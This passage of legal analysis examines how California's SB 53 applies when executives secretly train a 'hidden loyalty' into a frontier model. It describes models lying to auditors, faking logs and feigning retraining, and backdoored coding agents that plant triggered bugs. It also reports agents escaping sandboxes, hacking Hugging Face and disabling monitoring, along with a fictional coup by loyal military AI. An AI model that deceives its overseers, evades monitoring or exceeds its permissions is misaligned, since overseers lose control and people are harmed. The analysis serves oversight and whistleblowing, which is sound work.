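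xAI did not say who made the change, and none of these accounts shows that a leader ordered it. The episode matters for the word "unauthorized". Whoever edited the prompt evidently had the technical means to do so, and xAI still called the edit unauthorized, citing its policies and the bypassed review. That is the sense an employee needs, in which authority comes from the company's rules and not from the power to make the change.

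xAI's statement is only modest evidence of how the industry uses the word "unauthorized," because the company was publicly explaining an embarrassing failure and had good reason to describe the change that way. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an earlier incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publishing prompts makes a secret instruction in them much easier to notice, but it does not reveal a loyalty in the model's weights.

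### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The second type of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Authority and deception are not part of this definition, so an order from the top matters only if it affects whether the risk counts as catastrophic. If a model with a hidden loyalty causes a disaster of the required size by evading its users' control, or by committing serious crimes without human oversight, the disaster is a critical safety incident even if the whole board planned it.

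The wording leaves some doubt about smaller disasters. Suppose a planted weakness in hospital software could foreseeably have killed 200 people, and it killed three before engineers found it. The more natural reading is that the catastrophic risk never materialized, because that risk was of harm to more than 50 people. But an employee might argue that the three deaths resulted from it.

### Loss of control

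The third incident is "loss of control of a foundation model causing death or bodily injury". Unlike the control item, it does not specify whose control must be lost. The act's findings list "loss of control" as a separate danger alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and people who work on AI safety generally use the phrase for systems that nobody can steer anymore. A model that faithfully serves a chief executive is still under someone's control, even if that control is improper.

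The employee can argue that the company has lost control even though its chief executive has not. This argument is weaker under the loss-of-control item than under the control item, because the Legislature named the developer only in the control item. The better conclusion is that a loyalty ordered by company leaders does not normally amount to loss of control.

A model could evade control even when the order came from the top, if the loyalty outlasts the person who ordered it. For example, the board might remove the chief executive and tell engineers to retrain the model, and the model might pretend to have changed while still pursuing the former leader's goals. If someone is then hurt, the company has lost control on any reading. The same is true if the leaders cannot stop agents to which they gave a standing goal. An employee who warns that a loyalty cannot be turned off is therefore describing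 a different and more serious danger than one who says only that it serves the wrong person.

### Deceiving the developer

The fourth type of incident is the only one that requires no harm. A model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A chief executive who lies to the board about a training run has deceived the company, but the lie doesn't qualify because the model must do the deceiving.

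Some hidden loyalties would involve no deception of this kind. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved normally when the condition for their loyalty was absent, so an auditor who never created that condition would see nothing unusual. It is a stretch to call this a deceptive technique, since the model's loyalty has not been triggered. A model that recognizes an audit, denies its loyalty and alters its logs would more clearly be using one. The fourth incident therefore fits a capable model with a broad loyalty better than one with a simple trigger.

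If the model does deceive its overseers, the company can argue that the developer was not deceived because its chief executive knew everything. Under section 2332 and the adverse-interest exception, the answer will often depend on whether the leader was acting only for private ends. The employee can also argue that the incident concerns the "controls or monitoring of its frontier developer", and that a safety team's monitoring belongs to the company whatever its chief executive privately knows. In ordinary speech, a model that defeats that monitoring by lying to the people who run it has deceived the developer. A court should probably accept this argument when the leader acted alone. If the full board approved the deception, the model still deceived the safety team, but it is difficult to say that it deceived the company.

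The exclusion for evaluations presumably exists so that researchers can provoke deception in a test without having to report it. But an audit is also where an employee is most likely to discover that a model lies about its loyalties. The company could say that the audit was "designed to elicit this behavior", and the employee could answer that it was designed to get a truthful answer, not a lie. Logs from ordinary use that show the same deception would avoid this argument, so an auditor who catches a model lying in a test has good reason to look for them.

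## Would a secret order break SB 53's transparency duties?

An employee who cannot show a catastrophic risk may still be able to show that the company broke one of SB 53's transparency duties. To disclose a violation, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer "has violated" the chapter of the Business and Professions Code that contains those duties. The employee does not have to predict how many people the model will hurt, trace the harm to a single incident, or show that no human was overseeing the model. Employees outside the covered group can report the same breach under California's general whistleblower law.

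A breach of a transparency duty also gives the state a reason to act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected, but the report may achieve little else.

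The words "has violated" limit a violation disclosure to a breach that the employee believes has already happened, whereas a danger disclosure can concern future harm. The transparency duties do not forbid a hidden loyalty in itself. The company breaks a duty when staff skip a step it promised to follow, publish a false statement or miss a deadline. If an engineer reports a leader's order to the Attorney General before anyone has started training, the company could argue that it had not yet violated any duty. The engineer would have a stronger case if a manager had already left the training run off the list that a safety committee reviews.

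### Which duties bind which developers

| Duty | Who must follow it | How a secret order could lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Staff skip a review that the framework promises |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Leaders quietly drop the review |
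| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | The company releases the altered model without a new report |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | The summary describes tests of a version without the loyalty |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The summary omits a loyalty in a model that staff use |
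| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | The company claims that insiders cannot alter its models |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | The company claims that it completed every review |
| Report critical safety incidents on time | All frontier developers | Leaders conceal an incident that the loyalty caused |

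In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, and only the ban on false claims about the framework is limited to large ones. The Institute for Law & AI's summary differs, limiting the ban on false statements to large developers. Under the act's text, an engineer at a smaller developer can report a lie about catastrophic risk, but usually cannot report a departure from a safety plan that the company adopted voluntarily. All of these duties concern frontier models, so a loyalty in a smaller model will rarely breach them.

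### Breaking the company's own framework

A frontier AI framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. These include testing models for dangerous capabilities, reviewing the results before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and involving outside evaluators. The ten also include protecting unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and internal governance to ensure that staff carry all this out.

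The act requires a company to describe its safeguards and follow them, but lets the company decide what they are. It does not itself forbid an insider to alter a model's weights. If a company's framework requires two engineers to approve every change to the weights, an order to proceed with one approval violates the framework. But if the framework only limits access to authorized staff, a chief executive who has that access may be able to change the weights without violating it.

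The transparency duties help an employee who reports an order that the whole board approved. Such an order probably authorizes the change to the weights, which makes the change hard to report as a critical safety incident. But the board's approval does not excuse the company from following its framework. If the framework promises that a safety committee will review every model before release, the company breaks it by releasing a model the committee never reviewed.

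The directors could first remove the promise of committee review from the framework. A company has 30 days to publish a material change, so leaders who dropped the committee on 1 March and gave the order on 2 March could keep the change private until 31 March. An employee could reply that the company must comply with its published framework, so an unpublished amendment has no effect. The act does not settle the point. Either way, the company must eventually explain publicly why it removed the review. The Institute for Law & AI lists failure to publish that justification among the breaches employees can report.

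The protection for weights applies only while they are "unreleased", which the act does not define. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the model has arguably never released them. If a company publishes its weights for download, the protection probably ends then, but its leaders would need to plant the loyalty before publication.

A secret order could also make the company's tests irrelevant. Suppose evaluators test a model in May, and in June a leader has engineers train a loyalty into it and release it under the same name without new tests. Whether the June version needs new assessments and a new transparency report depends partly on the company's framework, which must explain how the company decides that it has "substantially modified" a model. If the framework ties this to gains in capability, the company could say the change wasn't substantial, because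 a loyalty changes whom the model serves and may not change what it can do. If the framework counts any further training that could affect safety, the company has probably broken it.

The employee can answer the capability argument by pointing to the size of the effect. A model that sabotages chosen customers has changed substantially in the ordinary sense, even if its test scores stay the same. A court might hesitate to let a company define "substantially" so narrowly that it excludes this, since the Legislature wanted the public to learn about risks and not just test scores. But the act refers to how "the large frontier developer determines" the matter, which favors the company if its definition is clear and honestly applied.

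### What companies promise

SB 53 does not require a framework to mention hidden objectives, the integrity of training data or executives' access to models. Its closest provision refers to "internal" parties who modify or transfer weights. A framework that covers insiders only in general terms could therefore satisfy the act and still give an employee little to cite.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its protections on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, lists three main categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them triggers security controls, and some ratings trigger further safeguards. Training a loyalty into a model would not necessarily raise its rating in any category, so an employee would probably have to show that the leaders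 planted it by getting around the security controls or another process that the framework promises.

OpenAI's framework also sets a higher threshold of harm than SB 53, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A loyalty that could kill 60 people may pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but falls far below that definition. OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many smaller risks, so the definition does not determine which promises apply. If a company argued that its framework covered only harm on the larger scale, it would face another problem, because SB 53 requires a framework for catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

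SB 53 also lets companies weaken or withdraw their promises, as long as they publish and justify the change. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. An employee at any of these companies, or at xAI, therefore needs to check the framework in force on the date of the breach, since an older version may contain a promise that no longer applied.

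A framework's promises are most useful to an employee disclosing a violation when they name a step, a person or a record. If a framework requires the security team to log every copy of the weights, an order to make an unlogged copy clearly violates it. It is harder to show that an order breaks a promise to maintain strong protection against insider threats, because the company can point to the protections it did maintain. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. If the state accepts vague frameworks, employees who disclose secret orders will find it harder to show a violation.

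### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute shows how much depends on a framework's wording. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

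OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.

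The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked that ability. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The forum commentary on the framework gives OpenAI some support, though, because its summary adds "probably" after stating that a High cybersecurity rating triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

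OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* complicates both positions. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards". That could itself be a misleading statement about complying with the framework if those safeguards included the ones the Midas Project had in mind; otherwise, it was accurate.

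The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. The complaint therefore does not establish what counts as a breach, but it does show that a company can defend itself by arguing that a rule is unclear and that it disclosed its interpretation. Leaders who order a hidden loyalty would find this defense much harder to use, because they cannot publish their interpretation without revealing the order.

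The Midas Project also worked only from public documents. It could compare OpenAI's framework with OpenAI's account of what it had done, but it could not check whether that account was true. An engineer who has seen a training run bypass a promised review has evidence that no outside group could get from a company's website.

### A false statement in a system card

SB 53 allows a company to publish its transparency report inside a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and risks. Suppose a large developer's system card reports that an audit found no hidden objectives in the model. The chief executive knows that two engineers have trained it to plant weaknesses in the software of chosen customers, including several hospitals. The safety researchers who ran the audit and wrote the card do not know this.

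The sentence in the card may be literally true. The audit may have found nothing, as happened with all of Lamerton and Roger's written prompts when the auditor did not know the beneficiary. But SB 53 forbids misleading statements as well as false ones. Readers will take the sentence as evidence that the model has no hidden objectives, while the head of the company knows that it has one. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would want to know about that objective, so the statement is materially misleading.

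It is less certain that the statement concerns catastrophic risk. Where it appears in the card is good evidence. If the company reports the audit among the assessments its framework requires, it has presented the result as information about catastrophic risk. But if the sentence appears in a section on honesty or tone, the company can argue that it was describing the model's character. What the loyalty does also matters. Sabotage of hospital software could kill many people, so a statement denying it naturally concerns catastrophic risk. In the product bias case, the same sentence would be just as misleading, but it would hide only that the model favors the leader's companies, which is far from a catastrophe.

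An employee may have a stronger case if the company made a false statement about its safeguards. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Suppose the company states in its card that nobody can change a model's weights without a second person's approval, and presents this as protection against sabotage. If the chief executive bypassed the rule, the statement is false even if the loyalty only makes the model promote the chief executive's other products. The company would argue that one exception for a commercial slant is not material. The employee could reply that the chief executive could bypass the rule in the same way for other purposes, including the sabotage it is meant to prevent.

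The ban on misleading statements probably covers statements to officials too, since it is not limited to published ones. A large developer must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If leaders planted a loyalty in a model that helps the company's researchers build the next model, a summary that reported no sign of the loyalty could be misleading. Few employees see these summaries, but the staff who draft them are likely to be covered employees.

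### The good-faith exception

The ban on false statements does not apply to what a company said in "good faith" if the statement was also reasonable at the time. The researchers in the example were honest and relied on an audit they had no reason to distrust, so neither would have done anything wrong. But SB 53 regulates the developer, and the statement is the developer's. The outcome therefore depends on whether a court looks at what the people who wrote the card knew or what the company knew.

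Agency law helps the employee more here than on the meaning of "unauthorized", because the state would be using the chief executive's knowledge against the company to protect people who relied on the card. The company could still invoke the adverse-interest exception, but that defense would be weak if the company profited from the loyalty or if a court decided that customers who trusted the card deserved protection.

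The company's two best defenses are also hard to combine. To avoid an incident of unauthorized modification, it would argue that the chief executive spoke for the company and authorized the change. To use the good-faith exception, it would argue that it did not know its card was misleading. But if the chief executive spoke for the company, then the company did know, and if not, the change to the weights was probably unauthorized. A careful lawyer could try to separate the two defenses, since permission and knowledge follow different rules, but they would still be awkward to argue together before a judge.

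Even if a court looked only at the people who wrote the card, the statement must have been reasonable. A company might fail that test, although everyone who worked on the card was honest, if it allowed one person to alter a model after its audit and never checked that it had released the audited version. Small checks, such as comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the released ones, could make a large difference.

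A company can also lose the protection of the good-faith exception. Suppose the engineer tells the safety team about the loyalty on 10 June, and the company repeats its claim in another model's card in August. The company can no longer say that it made the August claim unknowingly. The position of the original card is less clear, because the exception refers to when the company made the statement, and leaving a document online may not amount to making it again. Besides seeking a correction, an engineer who objects internally therefore makes the company's later statements harder to defend.

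The engineer does not need to resolve any of this before reporting. An engineer who received the order knows that the card is misleading and that the chief executive knew this when the company published it. That should usually be reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, even if a court later accepted the company's defense. Someone who only suspects a hidden loyalty after noticing strange training data has less reason to think anyone lied.

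### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. A developer that discovers more after its first report may amend it, so an incomplete investigation does not justify missing the deadline.

The 15 days run from discovery, and leaders who ordered a loyalty may understand its effects before anyone else. Suppose a planted weakness in hospital software injures three patients on 1 May. The chief executive realizes the cause that day, and a safety engineer works it out on 12 May. The deadline is 16 May if the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's, or 27 May if only the engineer's discovery counts. An employee who goes to the Attorney General on 20 May relies on the earlier date, so waiting until 28 May would be safer unless more patients are in danger, in which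 case the 24-hour rule would probably apply.

Employees may find it hard to learn whether their company has reported an incident, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and doesn't require companies to tell their staff about them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the rules encourage companies to tell employees about reports, because otherwise an employee might reasonably believe the company had missed the deadline and contact the Attorney General. A company hiding a loyalty has the opposite incentive. If it refuses to say whether it has filed a report, the employee has some reason to suspect that it hasn't.

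State officials have so far read the reporting duty narrowly. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

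According to KQED, the duty did not cover the attack because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because it occurred during the kind of safety evaluation that the law excludes. The second reason is doubtful, since the exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Snow also spoke before METR, a research nonprofit, reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. His statement therefore does not show how the state would treat proven deception.

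According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California notes in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving the company, outside a test of that behavior, and in a way that raised catastrophic risk, SB 53 required OpenAI to file an incident report even though nobody was hurt. The same rule would apply to a model that disabled monitoring to protect a hidden loyalty.

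### What the duties leave out

Almost all of the transparency duties concern catastrophic risk. In the product bias case, a company could test its model for help with weapons, report the results accurately, follow every step of its framework and still sell a secretly slanted assistant. The slant itself breaks none of those duties, so an employee would need to find a skipped safeguard or a false claim about safeguards.

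An employee could try to get around this limit by relying on the basic transparency report, but the argument would probably fail. Every frontier developer must publish a new model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions on its use, and neither item mentions catastrophic risk. The employee could argue that promoting the leader's companies is an intended use, since the leaders trained the model for that purpose, and that a report without it is incomplete. The wording allows this reading, but the other items in the list, such as the model's release date and supported languages, suggest that "intended uses" means what customers should use the model for. A court would probably see the hidden slant as the developer's purpose rather than a use of the model.

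### What the state can do about a breach

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its framework. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in just over $500 million a year. Nolan reports that the amount could depend on how long a breach lasts, but the act mentions only its severity. The act also doesn't explain how to count violations, so a misleading sentence repeated in four system cards might be one violation or four.

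Nobody else can sue for this penalty, so an employee cannot use it to force the company to follow its framework. The employee can sue only over retaliation, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. The penalty provision also leaves out frontier developers that are not large, so one that publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the act but does not face this penalty. Its employees can still report the breach, because the act protects reports of violations whether or not the state can punish them.

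SB 53 does not displace other laws, and California is already using some of them to sue OpenAI over its safety promises. The Los Angeles Times reports that the suit relies on a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. According to the Associated Press, the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. SB 53's penalty provision offers neither remedy. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and no court has ruled on the claims. The general ban could matter most in the product bias case, because it does not depend on catastrophic risk.

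The lawsuit also suggests how valuable an employee's account could be. In September 2026 the Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena and, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a company can withhold that much about a publicly known attack, investigators are unlikely to find a secret training order unless someone tells them which training run to ask about.

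## Which sabotage, theft and violence cases could qualify?

Leaders could order a hidden loyalty without breaking any promise in the company's framework or making a false statement about catastrophic risk. In that case, an employee who learns of the order would need to make a danger disclosure, which serious wrongdoing alone does not justify. Of the four test cases involving crime or violence, the agent theft case best fits SB 53's list of crimes, and the government system case could cause the most damage. But an order to sabotage software in hospitals or power systems is probably the easiest to report.

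### Attacks that nobody ordered

The employee must reasonably believe that the harm is foreseeable, and events in 2026 have made that belief easier to justify when the danger involves hacking. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* reported that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", citing models that had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom's proposals that month followed "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

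The attack on Hugging Face is the best-known example. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the platform "autonomously", and Florida cites the attack in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

These incidents show that models can carry out a cyberattack without a human directing it, but none of the accounts describes deaths or a loss near $1 billion. The employee must still explain how the company's own model could do harm on that scale. The company's tests of the model's hacking ability may help, because if the company rated the model as dangerous, it can hardly argue that nobody could foresee an attack by it.

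### Code sabotage: is a planted weakness a cyberattack?

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a story set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company and learn how the company filters its training data. They flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filter. The resulting coding agent inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software environment, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The bugs look like ordinary mistakes and are rare enough to keep the bug rate within the normal range for AI-written code.

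Within weeks, banks, defense contractors and government agencies are running the flawed code. The operatives use the flaws to take control of financial, military and industrial systems, and researchers at the AI company don't discover the cause for nine months. In the code sabotage case, the company's leaders take the operatives' place, so they would not need to steal credentials or sneak data past a filter.

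In this story, the model plants weaknesses without anyone noticing, and people break in later. A company could argue that only the break-in is a cyberattack, that people directed and carried it out, and that the model merely wrote bad code. Luskin asks whether SB 53's standard would cover the result of a "design vulnerability", and expects companies to exploit such uncertainty to narrow the law.

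The employee can answer that planting a hidden way into someone's software is already an attack. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, but the intruders used the backdoor against far fewer. Security specialists call the whole operation, including the planting of the backdoor, a supply-chain attack. California's main hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, also makes it a crime to knowingly provide, without permission, a means of unlawfully accessing a computer. The analogy to section 502 is imperfect, because SB 53 does not refer to that law, and someone who passes on a stolen password might break it without anyone calling the act a cyberattack.

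The form of the weakness also matters. Hidden instructions that erase a hospital's records on a set date are clearly an attack, even if nobody breaks in. A missing check in a login routine could be carelessness. The bugs Banerjee and Aarne imagine are mostly like the missing check, so no single file would prove intent. A pattern of sound code for most customers and weak code for those on a leader's list would prove it. An employee who has seen the training data may be the only person able to show that pattern.

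If a court decided that planting a weakness is not a cyberattack, the employee could still argue that the model had evaded its user's control. But the harm must also arise from a single incident involving the model. A company could say that a break-in nine months after the model wrote the code is a separate incident involving only people. Evidence of a joint plan would help the employee, such as a file in which the leaders record each planted flaw or a date on which they intend to use the flaws.

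#### Which customers the leaders chose

Even if planting the weakness is a cyberattack, whether the case qualifies will usually depend on who the customers are. Suppose the leaders choose 300 retailers and the weakness lets a rival disrupt their inventory systems. The retailers lose sales, which probably do not count as property, and nobody is in physical danger. If the leaders instead choose companies that supply software for hospital drug pumps or power stations, the danger to public safety is obvious, and the employee only has to show that the harm could be large enough.

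The harm from a power outage depends heavily on how long it lasts and what the weather is like. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored it within hours. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, many of them for days, and the state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A weakness that lets an intruder destroy grid equipment that takes weeks to replace therefore probably creates a catastrophic risk, while one that only lets an intruder switch off a grid for an afternoon may not.

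Banerjee and Aarne's story ends with the government and companies rewriting years of software because they can no longer tell safe code from sabotaged code. That would cost far more than $1 billion, but the cost may not count as a property loss. In *Aas v. Superior Court* (2000), California's Supreme Court held that homeowners could not sue in negligence over building defects that had not yet caused damage. The Legislature later changed the rule for new homes. By analogy, a company could argue that software with an unexploited vulnerability is defective but undamaged. The employee would do better to rely on the harm that intruders could do by exploiting the vulnerability.

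Before making a danger disclosure, an engineer should try to learn which customers are on the list, what their software controls, and whether one signal activates every weakness. The engineer should also try to learn whether anyone inside the company watches or directs the sabotage as it happens, since that could count as human oversight.

### Agent theft: whose money is it?

SB 53 lists theft and extortion, so the agent theft case easily meets the conduct requirement, at least when leaders set a general goal and leave the agents to choose the victims. The phrase "including theft by false pretense" also covers an agent that tricks a clerk into approving a payment.

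A theft of more than $1 billion in one operation is foreseeable, because hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. An employee could cite it to show that such a loss is realistic if the agents have access to accounts of that size.

Leaders who wanted to stay hidden would probably steal more slowly, which would make SB 53 less likely to cover the theft. If agents took $3 a week from each of eight million accounts, they would take $24 million a week and pass $1 billion in the 42nd week. The employee would have to argue that almost ten months of small thefts were a single incident, and a court might well see them as a series instead.

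A hidden loyalty could also make a leader rich without theft. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that hedge funds use for analysis, which an attacker has trained to be too optimistic about certain securities. The attacker buys those securities before the funds act on the advice. Banerjee and Aarne doubt an outsider would find this worthwhile, given the technical work and the attention of regulators. A company's leaders would find it easier because they already control the training. But market manipulation is not on SB 53's list of crimes. It would also be hard to call this theft by false pretense, since the funds chose to trade and the leader's profit comes from the rise in price.

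Even a fast and enormous theft may not endanger anyone's safety, so the requirement of public danger usually decides the case. The employee therefore needs to know whose accounts the agents can reach and what the money pays for. If the agents empty the account from which a state pays for home nursing, for example, patients may go without care within days. The stolen sum by itself can make the risk catastrophic, so the employee would not also have to predict more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger to the patients would only have to be specific and substantial.

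Extortion is more promising for the employee, because the threat may endanger people. Agents that lock a hospital's computers and demand payment are committing both a cyberattack and extortion, which under California law includes the use of ransomware. Agents could now plausibly reach such systems. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that James Uthmeier, Florida's Attorney General, cited a break-in by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government health care system when he asked a court to stop the company from developing new models. Uthmeier is suing OpenAI, so this is one side's account of the incident.

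An employee could strengthen a report of the plan with records of the agents' permissions, any limits on the size of their transfers, and the kinds of victim in the training examples. Examples in which the agent threatens to cut off a service are better evidence of danger to the public than those in which it moves money.

### Government systems: SB 53 does not list a coup

Forethought gives an example, set in 2030, of what a hidden loyalty in military systems might lead to. Nathan Reeves runs a government project to build superintelligent AI. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a secret loyalty to himself into every later system. Security tests don't detect the loyalty, and the military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to him. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots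 to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. In the government system case, the person in Reeves's position runs a private company.

The loss of an elected government is perhaps the worst outcome in any of the test cases, but SB 53 does not count it as a harm. Forethought's story mentions no deaths, and the law does not list treason, insurrection or kidnapping among the crimes that a model might commit. An employee who warned the Attorney General only that a model could overturn the constitutional order would not have described a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

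The employee should therefore describe the physical danger. Armed robots surrounding a government building are likely to meet resistance, and more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are easy to foresee. Of the listed kinds of conduct, evasion of a user's control fits best, because the military is the user and the model disobeys its lawful commands. The item on crimes without human oversight is less useful, because Reeves orders the robots to move at the decisive moment and a company could say that a human directed them.

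How soon the danger could arise also matters. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that these coups would require AI far more capable than any that existed then, and military systems that were both fully autonomous and widely deployed. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, in areas such as intelligence analysis, logistics and cybersecurity. It is therefore easy to foresee that the military will use a commercial model somewhere, but harder to foresee that the model will control weapons. An employee would struggle to describe a "specific and substantial" danger if the company sells the Army a tool for summarizing documents, but not if it supplies the software that steers armed drones.

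Even then, some sabotage would fit the law awkwardly. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that behaves normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to attack its target. Failing to attack an enemy is not murder or assault, but the drone has evaded its operator's control. The victims would be the soldiers it was supposed to protect, and a company could argue that soldiers in combat are not "the public". That argument seems weak if the same drones also guard civilians.

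#### The exclusion for federal activity

A company might invoke SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity, since the military can lawfully buy and use armed systems. That defense should fail when the model follows a private executive's orders over a commanding officer's, because the danger comes from a loyalty the government didn't know about.

The question is harder if the beneficiary holds federal office. Forethought also imagines a head of state who presses for military systems that obey him. The systems are then trained to follow both him and the law, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. If the President openly asked for this and the Defense Department agreed, a company could fairly argue that it was supplying a lawful federal program. If the company's leaders secretly added loyalty to the President as a favor to him, the government as an institution would not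 have asked for it, and the exclusion should not apply. An employee may not be able to tell which happened, so a written contract or specification that omits the loyalty would be valuable evidence.

The exclusion does not mention state or local government, so it does not cover a model that runs a city's emergency dispatch or a state-owned dam, whoever ordered the hidden loyalty. These systems may also be a more immediate danger than robot armies. If a dispatch model secretly sent ambulances to a leader's properties first, people elsewhere could die, though probably in separate incidents. A model that ignored an order to open a dam's floodgates could kill many people at once.

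State law cannot authorize anyone to reveal classified information, so an engineer on a military project is safer taking a concern to a federal authority cleared to receive that information.

### Incitement: would encouraging a killing be murder?

Lamerton and Roger built a working example of the incitement case, but their models only encouraged violence. An employee must therefore explain why encouraging someone else to commit violence is one of the listed crimes.

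FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* shows that section 31 makes people who "advised and encouraged" a crime principals in it, even if they were not present. This means the law holds them responsible for the crime itself. If a human urged a man to shoot a candidate's rival and he did it, the human could be guilty of murder. The test in SB 53 is whether a model's conduct would be murder "if committed by a human", so the same encouragement from a model could qualify.

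Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has already made a similar argument. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT. According to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Florida, like California, can treat someone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI told the site ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting. According to WLRN, the company has also said that the product answered questions and did not encourage the gunman. That defense would not help leaders who had trained a model to encourage violence. But Uthmeier's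 statement was a prosecutor's opinion and does not bind California courts.

#### What a human would have to intend

Encouraging a killing is not enough to make someone guilty of murder in California. In *People v. Long* (1987), quoted by the legal research site Alexi, the court also required that the person know the perpetrator's purpose and intend to commit the offense or at least make it easier. The phrase "if committed by a human" seems meant to keep a company from escaping liability by arguing that a model has no intentions and so its words can never be murder. A court could ask what intent it would infer if a person said the same things in the same circumstances.

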